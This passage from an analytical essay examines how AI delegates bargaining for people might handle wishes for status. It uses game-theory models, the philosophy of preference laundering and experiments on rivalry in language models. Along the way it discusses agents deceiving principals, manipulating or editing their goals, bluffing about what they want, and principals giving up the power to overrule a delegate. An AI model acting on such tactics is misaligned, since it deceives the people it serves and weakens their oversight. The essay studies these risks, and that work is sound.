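Underpeople might also help people who only want to avoid coming last. If six neighbours share a street with six underpeople, no human has to be in the bottom half. This could comfort people like the participants in Kuziemko's experiments who gambled to escape last place, as long as they count the underpeople in the ranking. But Ana and Ben still could not each rank above the other.

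Making the underpeople more convincing helps only up to a point. An artificial being that closely resembles a person may be more satisfying to outrank, but there is also more reason to suspect that it has interests. If the agent knows that the being has no interests and lets Ana think otherwise, the agent is deceiving her again. The proposal works best for someone who can enjoy the deference while knowing that nobody is giving it.

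### Changing the wish

If Ben stops wanting to be first, nobody needs to deceive him or build anyone to rank below him. People sometimes talk each other out of such wishes. In the discussion of Goetz's essay on friendly AI, one participant said that he regularly tried to persuade others to find happiness in pursuits where everyone can gain. But he did not want an AI to hold such conversations with people all over the world, or to give everybody the illusion of high status.

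He didn't explain the difference, but a plausible explanation is that Ben can argue back against a neighbour, who often fails to persuade him. If an agent were persuasive enough to talk Ben into anything, his agreement would be weak evidence that its arguments were good. The agent would also have a reason to target whichever principal was easier to persuade. Delegates could address this by specifying the permitted methods of persuasion in the agreement, or by letting Ben's own delegate advise him on what he hears.

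Some people hope that reflection will be enough. Coherent extrapolated volition, the proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they knew and understood more, depends on reflection. One participant in the same discussion argued that, after extrapolation, the film star Elizabeth Taylor would understand that not everyone can have high status and that people would have to settle on some solution, perhaps putting fake people in the lower places or editing everyone's goals.

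But Ana probably already knew that Ben can't also be first, and understanding this gives her no reason to want first place any less. Reflection is more useful when a wish for rank rests on a mistake. Ana may expect a lead over her neighbours to make her happier than it will, or may have confused wanting the sea view with wanting a view that Ben lacks. If what remains is a pure rank goal, extrapolation doesn't change it. In Yudkowsky's original description of the proposal, the AI acts where people's extrapolated wishes agree and holds back where they conflict, so it would do nothing for Ana's wish or Ben's, though somebody would still end up with the bigger house.

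The participant who used Elizabeth Taylor as an example added that this would be terrible for people who now have high status, at least compared with an AI that favoured them. Another participant thought dictators would lose the one thing that makes anyone care about them, and that many people's extrapolated wishes would include punishing them. A third suggested that the powerful might still prefer equal treatment to dying after a natural lifespan.

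Both replies could be right, depending on what the person on top would otherwise have. Suppose Carla is securely first in a street of four, and the place is worth 100 to her. An equal draw for first place gives her an expected 25, so the merger has to bring her at least 75 in other benefits to make up the loss. Much longer life would probably be enough for most people. An AI that imposed the result of an extrapolation wouldn't need Carla's consent, but a voluntary merger would, and she may control much of what the others hope to share.

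If neuroscience made it possible, the agent could offer to remove the wish to rank above others, which would be more direct than reflection. Someone who hates her own envy might accept at once. But an agent that counted only how satisfied people were afterwards would have a reason to edit every principal until they wanted whatever was easiest to provide. The agreement therefore has to say which goals the agent serves, and the safest choice is the goals people had when they signed.

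Editing away the wish to be first is not attractive to someone who still has that wish. Suppose the agent removes it from both neighbours and makes them equal. Before the edit, Ana values that result at *t*, the value she gives to a tie. If *t* is below one half, she would rather toss a coin for the top place, even though she knows the edit would leave her perfectly content.

Only one of them has to change. If Ben no longer minds coming second, Ana can be first and neither has cause to complain. But each delegate will propose that the other principal change, which renews the original conflict. As with private worlds, the neighbours could first draw lots for the top place, then let the loser decide whether to have his wish edited. If Ana wins, Ben loses nothing by having the option and may be glad of it. This works less well if Ana's pleasure in coming first depends on Ben minding.

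### Leaving the wish out of the sum

The agent could also leave people's wishes unchanged but not count some of them. John Harsanyi, whose theorem supports the weighted sum, argued for this in his 1977 essay *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour*. He thought a social utility function should exclude antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice, while still counting the people who have them as members of the community. His reason was that utilitarian duties rest on goodwill towards everyone, and goodwill towards one person can't oblige anyone to help him hurt another.

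Harsanyi also set aside choices people make rashly or in strong excitement. Heath (1988), in *von Neumann/Morgenstern Decision Making and Harsanyi's Theory of Justice*, objects that this puts individual liberty at risk. The objection seems at least as strong against setting aside envy, because somebody has to decide which of Ana's ambitions are envious. She may want to be the best gardener in the street without wishing Ben any harm.

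The philosopher Ronald Dworkin, in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), drew a different distinction, between *personal* preferences, which are for one's own enjoyment of some good or opportunity, and *external* preferences, which are about what other people should get. Dworkin argued that counting external preferences amounts to counting some people twice. If a town must choose between a swimming pool and a theatre, and people who never swim vote for the pool because they admire athletes, their votes give each swimmer's wish extra weight. Malicious preferences make their target count for less than one person.

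Ana's wish to rank above Ben is personal in that it concerns her own place and external in that it concerns his. Dworkin accepted that the two kinds of preference are often too entangled for a political system to separate, which was one of his reasons for giving individuals rights that majorities can't override. A delegate that knows Ana well might separate them better, perhaps by asking how she would feel if Ben got an identical cabin next door. The part of her wish that would remain in that case would be personal.

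Robert Goodin's *Laundering Preferences* (1986) gave the practice of disregarding some preferences its usual name. Goodin distinguished filters on the preferences that go into a collective decision from filters on the results, such as rights, and defended the first. He argued partly that people often have preferences about their own preferences. For example, someone ashamed of her envy may prefer that nobody act on it.

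The AI researcher Stuart Russell has listed the idea as an option. His slides, published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), include the suggestion to "zero out" preferences of negative altruism, such as sadism, pride and envy. In the neighbours' formula, this means replacing Ana's *a* − α*b* with *a*.

### What the exclusion would change

If both neighbours have the same α, below 1, and the agent weights them equally, leaving out the wish does not change which projects the agent chooses. The agent maximises (1 − α)(*a* + *b*) with the wish and *a* + *b* without it, and any project that raises one of these totals also raises the other.

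It makes a large difference if only one of them is envious. Suppose Ana's alpha is 0.8 and Ben's is 0. With equal weights the agent maximises

(*a* − 0.8*b*) + *b* = *a* + 0.2*b*

so it counts a gain for Ben at only a fifth of a gain for Ana. If the neighbours have 17 to divide, she gets all of it. This is the kind of unfairness Dworkin had in mind, since Ana gets more because she minds what Ben has. Leaving out her envy removes the advantage. But Ben's delegate can get the same result by bargaining. If Ana's weight is about 0.36 and Ben's 0.64, the agent values a unit for either of them equally, and nobody has asked it to ignore anything.

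Exclusion also means the delegates don't have to prove how envious their principals are. If both neighbours really have an alpha of 0.4 but Ana's delegate claims 0.8, the sum becomes 0.6*a* + 0.2*b*, and the agent favours Ana. Ben's delegate can exaggerate too, so both may prefer a rule that ignores such claims.

The rule doesn't lead to waste in the two-person case. If both alphas are below 1, any change that both neighbours prefer gives each of them a real gain, so an agent that ignored their envy would also want to make it. But the rule can leave one of them worse off than before. In the earlier example of a bypass that saves Ana 10 and Ben 7, the agent would build the road, and with an alpha of 0.8 Ben's utility would fall by 1.

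With three people, an agent that ignores feelings about rank can miss an arrangement that is better for everyone, because it has no reason to look for one. When Ana dreaded last place and Ben and Carla cared mostly about winning, all three did better if Ana always took the middle place and the other two tossed a coin for first.

A proposal from the discussion of private worlds tries to keep the advantages of both approaches. It assumes that each person's utility depends on their own experiences and on other people's, and it has two rounds of bargaining. Before the first round, the AI alters each person's utility function by fixing everyone else's experiences at what that person would like best, a step the inventor called "denosing". Ana's *a* − 0.8*b* becomes *a* plus a constant, because *b* is now fixed at its best value for her. The AI then finds a fair bargain between the altered functions.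 In the second round it bargains again with the original functions, and nobody can end up below what the first round gave them.

Envy can't reduce what anyone gets from the first round, but it still counts in the second, when the parties look for changes that suit everyone. In the three-person example, the second round would let the neighbours agree on Ana's middle place. But if the bypass is the only project available, the first round builds it and Ana has no reason to give it up in the second, so Ben stays 1 below where he started. The proposal assumed that everyone would die without an agreement, and Ben's loss is small compared with that. Ana and Ben, however, could carry on living as they do now without one, so Ben's delegate would ask for some compensation before signing.

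### Would Ana still send a delegate?

Harsanyi, Dworkin and Goodin were asking what a society or a government ought to take into account, but a merger is a contract that Ana can refuse. If she wants above all to rank higher than Ben, an agreement that requires the merged agent to ignore this doesn't serve the goal she sent her delegate to pursue. Her delegate is unfaithful if it signs against her wishes.

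An agent that ignores the wish to rank above others may still satisfy it, since some ranking will come about anyway. If the top place is worth 100 to each of two equal rivals, each can expect 25 from fighting for it. Ana would do better to join an agent that ignored rank if she expected it to leave her on top more than a quarter of the time. But delegates can often predict the ranking. If Ana's house is already bigger and the agent has no reason to change this, Ben knows that he will come second, just as he would under an agreement to preserve the existing ranking. A rule that looks neutral therefore favors whoever is ahead, and Ben's delegate has good reason to ask for a draw as well.

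For most people the other benefits would probably be large enough. Someone with an alpha of 0.4 wants many things that an agent can provide, and might agree to have her envy ignored if everyone else's was too. She might even compare the agent to a decent lawyer, who represents a client loyally but won't help him ruin his neighbour for pleasure.

It is harder to find terms for people whose wish to rank above others is extreme. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* warns that AI agents that value harming others for its own sake would be more likely to choose costly conflict over a peaceful settlement. That is a reason to build delegates that don't take on their principals' spite, but a spiteful principal would have a reason to want one that does. If Ana cares only about standing above Ben, an agreement that leaves out this wish leaves out everything she wants, so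 she would merge only on terms that give her a good enough chance of the top place.

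## Would AI delegates compete for rank even when their principals care little about it?

Someone who cares only about her own income can sometimes earn more by sending a spiteful agent, one that wants to beat the other side. Economists call this *strategic delegation*. If it works for AI delegates, they could compete for rank on behalf of people who have no wish to outrank anyone.

Yang and Zhai (2025), in *Ten Principles of AI Agent Economics*, expect most AI agents to act as proxies for people, and to cooperate or clash to the extent that those people's interests align or conflict. Strategic delegation breaks this link, because the principal deliberately chooses an agent whose goals differ from her own.

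### Why send an agent that wants something else?

The economist John Vickers set out the idea in *Delegation and the theory of the firm* (1985). He quotes Thomas Schelling's remark that extortionists employ thugs or sadists because such people will carry out a threat that a calculating person would drop once it had failed.

Vickers's example is a firm deciding whether to enter a monopolist's market. Suppose Ben has the only café in the street and earns 10. If Ana opens a second café and he puts up with it, they earn 4 each. If he starts a price war, he earns 1 and she loses 2. Ana opens because she knows that Ben will then earn more by putting up with her. But if Ben has handed the café to a manager who can't bear rivals, and whom he can't overrule, Ana stays out and Ben keeps his 10 without a price war.

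### Two honey sellers

Suppose Ana and Ben sell honey at a weekly market and have no costs. If Ana brings x and Ben brings y, the price is 1 − x − y and Ana earns x(1 − x − y).

An ordinary delegate maximises only Ana's profit, so it brings (1 − y)/2. If Ben's delegate is ordinary too, each brings 1/3, the price is 1/3, and each neighbour earns 1/9.

Suppose instead that Ana's delegate maximises her profit minus Ben's, which gives it an alpha of 1. It maximises (x − y)(1 − x − y), and the best x is 1/2 whatever Ben brings. Extra honey lowers the price for both of them, and this delegate counts Ben's loss as a gain. Ben's ordinary delegate responds by cutting back to 1/4. The price falls to 1/4, Ana earns 1/8 and Ben earns 1/16. Ana earns more than before, although she doesn't care what Ben earns.

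She couldn't have done this herself. If Ben brought only 1/4, she would be tempted to bring 3/8, which would earn her 9/64, a little more than 1/8. Ben would expect this, so he wouldn't cut back to 1/4. Her delegate's rivalry helps her by removing that temptation.

But Ben can send a rivalrous delegate too. A delegate that maximises its principal's profit minus α times the other principal's brings (1 − (1 − α)y)/2 when the other side brings y. The table shows what Ana earns with different pairs of delegates.

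| Ana's delegate | Ben's alpha is 0 | Ben's alpha is 1/3 | Ben's alpha is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha 0 | 0.111 | 0.090 | 0.063 |
| Alpha 1/3 | 0.120 | 0.094 | 0.056 |
| Alpha 1 | 0.125 | 0.083 | 0 |

If both delegates have an alpha of 1/3, neither neighbour can gain by switching to a different delegate. Each earns 3/32 (about 0.094), less than the 1/9 (about 0.111) they would earn with ordinary delegates, whose alpha is 0. If 0 and 1/3 were the only choices, the neighbours would be in a prisoner's dilemma, since each would earn more by choosing 1/3 whatever the other did.

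This is the limiting case of a result by Miller and Pazgal (2001), in *The equivalence of price and quantity competition with delegation*. In their model, each of two owners pays a manager according to the firm's own profit plus a weight times the rival's profit. When the managers choose quantities, the equilibrium weight is −z/(z + 2), where z measures how closely the products compete. As the products become identical, z approaches 1 and the weight approaches −1/3.

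With identical honey, there are also lopsided equilibria. If Ben knows that Ana's delegate has an alpha of 1, his best response is to send an ordinary one, so each neighbour has a reason to commit first.

Merged delegates would bring a total of 1/2, sell at a price of 1/2 and earn 1/8 for each neighbour. Merging adds 1/72 to each neighbour's earnings if the alternative is a pair of ordinary delegates, and 1/32, more than twice as much, if the alternative is a pair of rivals with an alpha of 1/3. Strategic delegation therefore gives the neighbours a stronger reason to merge.

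If the two sellers merged, their customers would lose. The rivals bring 3/4 of honey to market and the merged agent only 1/2, so a merger of the two sellers alone is a cartel. An agent that also served the customers would bring more.

### When does a rivalrous delegate pay?

Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, studied owners who pay their managers for sales as well as profit. When firms choose quantities, each owner rewards sales in the hope that rival managers will produce less. Two firms with the same costs each earn 28% less profit than they would if their managers maximised profit alone.

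The scheme works only if the rival managers know about it. If Ana's delegate secretly has an alpha of 1, Ben's still brings 1/3, the price falls to 1/6, and Ana earns 1/12 instead of 1/9. Bloomfield, in a University of Chicago dissertation, reports descriptive evidence that fits this. Firms adjusted their production when rivals disclosed paying executives for revenue, but he found no similar response to undisclosed contracts.

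AI delegates may be better suited to this than managers. Dai expected AIs to merge easily because they could inspect one another's goals, and Ana could use the same kind of inspection to prove that her delegate really is a rival.

Ben could respond by sending a delegate that ignores the attitude of Ana's delegate. Fershtman and Judd point out that when one owner orders a fixed output, the other owner can't influence it. If Ben's delegate always brings 1/3, Ana earns most by bringing 1/3 too, and both get 1/9. Fershtman and Judd thought that owners wouldn't want such rigid orders when demand or costs were uncertain, because managers need room to react. A capable delegate might be able to adjust to the market while still ignoring the other delegate's attitude.

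Rivalry also raises profits only in some markets. If the products differ and sellers compete on price, a seller who keeps her price high encourages the other to do the same, so owners want managers who compete less aggressively. In Miller and Pazgal's model with z = 1/2, each owner gives her manager a positive weight of 1/3 on the rival's profit. Each firm then charges 0.75 instead of 0.67 and earns 0.47 instead of 0.44, compared with 0.5 each if they merged. Aggarwal and Samwick (1996) argue in *Executive Compensation, Strategic Competition, and Relative Performance Evaluation* that the need to soften competition can explain why shareholders tie executives' pay so loosely to performance.

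The number of rivals matters too. A monopolist has no rival to intimidate, and in a large market each firm is too small to affect what the others do. Fershtman and Judd prove that owners go back to rewarding profit alone as the number of firms grows.

In the simplest version of Tullock's contest, two rivals for a rank that each values at 100 will each spend 25. Ana would still choose 25 if she could commit first, because a small increase in her spending hardly changes Ben's best reply. But if the place is worth 100 to her and only 50 to Ben, she gains by sending a delegate that will spend 50 whatever Ben does. Ben then spends nothing, and Ana keeps 50 instead of the 44 she could expect from an ordinary contest. In this model, an aggressive delegate is more useful to the side that values the place more.

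### Status goals as a bargaining position

Suppose Ana and Ben have a fixed sum of 1 to divide and get nothing if they fail to agree. Ana cares only about her own share, so she would accept any offer. A delegate bargaining for her with α = 0.8 would refuse anything below α/(1 + α), or about 0.44, as in the neighbours' earlier projects. If Ben can make one final offer, he must then offer 0.44 instead of almost nothing. If the delegates instead give each side its minimum and split the rest equally, Ana gets 0.72.

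Ana could order her delegate to hold out for 0.72, but a fixed demand works only if she knows how much is at stake. A delegate told to accept no less than 7 would turn down a deal worth 6 in total, whereas a delegate given an alpha can adjust its demand to a sum of any size. Ben would also find it hard to disprove Ana's claim to care about status, because a sizeable minority of survey respondents answer as if they cared a great deal about relative income.

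If Ben's delegate also claims an alpha of 0.8, they split the sum equally, just as two delegates without status goals would. But each now refuses any share below 0.44, so they can agree only on splits between 0.44 and 0.56. If both have an alpha of 1, they can agree only on an equal split, and if both alphas are above 1, they can't agree on any split. In general, a split acceptable to both exists only if the product of the two alphas is no more than 1.

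The tactic can also fail when only Ana uses it. If Ben offers 0.4 and her delegate refuses, she gets nothing, though she would have preferred 0.4. If she can overrule the refusal, Ben has no reason to offer more. So the tactic gives her a reason to give up the power to overrule her delegate, or to convince Ben that she has.

### Does merging remove the motive?

After a merger, one agent decides how much honey both neighbours bring to market, and an aggressive delegate has nobody left to intimidate. But the delegates must first agree on terms, and each can point to what its principal would earn if the talks failed. Suppose they agree to give each neighbour that amount plus half of whatever the merger adds. The merged profit is 1/4, so Ana gets

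1/8 + (A − B)/2

where A and B are what she and Ben would earn without a merger. If both delegates are ordinary, A and B are equal and each neighbour gets 1/8. If Ana's delegate has an alpha of 1 and Ben's is ordinary, A is 1/8 and B is 1/16. Ana then gets 5/32, or about 0.156, and Ben gets 3/32.

Ana's alpha is still zero, but under this rule her share depends only on the gap between her fallback and Ben's. When she chooses a delegate, she therefore has the incentives of someone with an alpha of 1. She would give up some of her fallback income if doing so reduced Ben's by more.

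Ben has the same incentives. If he also sends a delegate with an alpha of 1, each would bring 1/2 to market if the talks failed, and the price would fall to zero. The neighbours still merge on equal terms and get 1/8 each, but a breakdown would now leave them with nothing instead of 1/9 each. Merging therefore moves the motive for rivalry from the market to the bargaining over terms, where it is stronger, with an equilibrium alpha of 1 instead of 1/3.

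The delegates could weaken the motive by agreeing on a fallback that doesn't depend on any delegate's design. In the honey market this might be 1/9 each, or what the neighbours earned in some earlier year. Having the merged agent ignore professed envy wouldn't be enough, because Ana's delegate could still refuse to sign.

The merged agent might also take the professed goal at face value. If the joint utility function copied the goals of Ana's delegate instead of Ana's own, the agent would keep holding Ben down to satisfy a wish that nobody has. To avoid this, each delegate would need to learn what the other's principal actually wants, which a bluffing delegate tries to hide.

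### What language models do

So far, delegates have been rivalrous only because their principals made them so, but some language models may already be a little rivalrous themselves. In *neuralFOMO*, Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of envy in eight models: GPT-5-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Small 3.2, Grok 3 mini, DeepSeek V3 and a version of Qwen 3.

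Each model chose one of four options that gave points to itself and to a rival model. It could change its choice after learning whether it was slightly ahead, far ahead, slightly behind or far behind, and again after learning the rival's move. The researchers supplied that move instead of having the rival model play. They ran 896 conversations for each of three sets of payoffs, covering every combination of 56 model pairings, four status messages and four rival moves.

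The table gives each option's pair of payoffs, with the model's own points first, and then the range of alphas for which that option would be best.

| Option | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 and 7 (below 0.20) | 5 and 7 (below 0.17) | 5 and 9 (below 0.13) |
| B | 4 and 2 (0.20 to 1) | 4 and 1 (0.17 to 0.67) | 4 and 1 (0.13 to 1) |
| C | 1 and −1 (only tied, at 1) | 2 and −2 (0.67 to 0.75) | 1 and −2 (1 to 2) |
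| D | −3 and −5 (above 1) | −1 and −6 (above 0.75) | −3 and −4 (above 2) |

A model that cared only about its own points would always choose A. In the first set, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 chose B in every turn, giving up a point to finish ahead. Claude defended B by saying that both models gained from it, although A would have given both of them more. GPT-5-mini said more directly that A would leave it behind. Llama 4 Maverick was the most aggressive, and in the second set it moved to options that reduced its own points but reduced its rival's more. In one conversation, Qwen 3 began with A and switched to C after its rival made an aggressive move. It lost 4 points by switching, which no alpha below 1 can explain. Grok 3 mini mostly pursued its own points.

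The scores that the researchers built from these choices are harder to interpret. As they define it, their "self-first" score rises as a model gives up more of its own points, so A scores 0 and B scores 0.125. They call Mistral consistently cooperative because it reliably chose B on grounds of fairness, but they call Claude's choices competitive even though it also chose B. Some of the models' reasoning was wrong. A DeepSeek model justified losing 3 points while its rival lost 4 partly by saying that this would limit the rival's lead to one point, when the DeepSeek model would have led by one point.

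The researchers also adapted four psychological questionnaires. On one about being outdone by another model, average envy ratings ranged from 4.7 to 6.7 out of 7, with GPT-5-mini among the highest and Claude Haiku among the lowest. But the answers changed with the setting. Gemini 2.0 Flash called a rival's superior intelligence infuriating, yet it was the most modest of the eight models when it compared itself with an imaginary sibling. The models largely avoided hostile answers to questions about the workplace, and they mostly denied being envious when asked directly.

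Some newer models err in the opposite direction. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), models were told to maximise their own payoff and chose between a local action and a query that benefited the whole group. When the model's own share of that benefit was too small to make the query its better option, Anthropic's Fable still made the query 97.9% of the time and Opus 46.3%, although both always identified the option with the higher payoff for themselves. A principal who sent such a model to bargain for her might find it too generous, which would give her another reason to ask for a tougher one.

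### How much of this is the prompt?

The framing of the experiment probably explains much of this rank-seeking. The system prompt in *neuralFOMO* told the models that they were taking part in a 100-point evaluation, and later messages told them who was ahead. A model could reasonably conclude that its task was to win, in which case choosing B was just following instructions. *neuralFOMO* doesn't report a version of the game without this framing, so its results can't show whether the models had a standing preference for being ahead or were responding sensibly to the prompt.

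Other experiments show how easily such choices shift. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) multiplied all the payoffs in a repeated prisoner's dilemma by the same factor, which shouldn't affect a player with consistent preferences over payoffs. Five widely used commercial models changed how often they cooperated, and they differed so much that the average described none of them. In a similar experiment, *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) found that models often reversed their behaviour when the prompt was in Vietnamese instead of English. With one set of Vietnamese payoffs, Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to have misread the numbers and tried to maximise its own penalties.

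If a model's choices depend on the language of the prompt, it has no single alpha for a researcher to measure. This sensitivity is only partly reassuring, because real delegates will also meet rankings, ratings and reports of what a competitor earned, which may have the same effect as the messages in the experiment. A delegate could therefore treat a situation as a contest even if its principal doesn't want one.

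In a real market, instructions seem to matter less. Before Anthropic's Project Deal, employees told Claude how they wanted their agents to negotiate, and the company wrote these wishes into the agents' prompts. According to Particle News' *Anthropic's Project Deal Proves Agent-to-Agent Commerce Works*, the instructions had little effect on whether an item sold or at what price. The strength of the model mattered more. The stronger model got better prices and completed about two more deals per person, according to VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment*.

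This suggests that, with the models of that time, Ana couldn't have gained much just by telling her delegate to be tough. But the employees were trading ping-pong balls and snowboards with colleagues, and asking for a negotiating style is much milder than ordering a delegate to beat Ben. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) also cites contrary evidence from an experiment by Imas and colleagues, in which agents' results varied substantially from one principal to another.

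*When LLM Agents Negotiate* uses a method that could help answer this question. It fixes what each agent should maximise in a supply-chain negotiation and compares the outcome with the game's theoretical equilibrium. This distinguishes agents that create value from those that give it away to the other side, or destroy it through delay or by accepting a deal worse than none. A researcher could run such negotiations twice, once with the other side's payoff visible to the agents and once with it hidden, in a game where this information shouldn't affect what a profit-maximiser does. If an agent told to maximise only its principal's profit turned down more good deals when it could see the other side's gains, it would be acting on an alpha that its principal never gave it.
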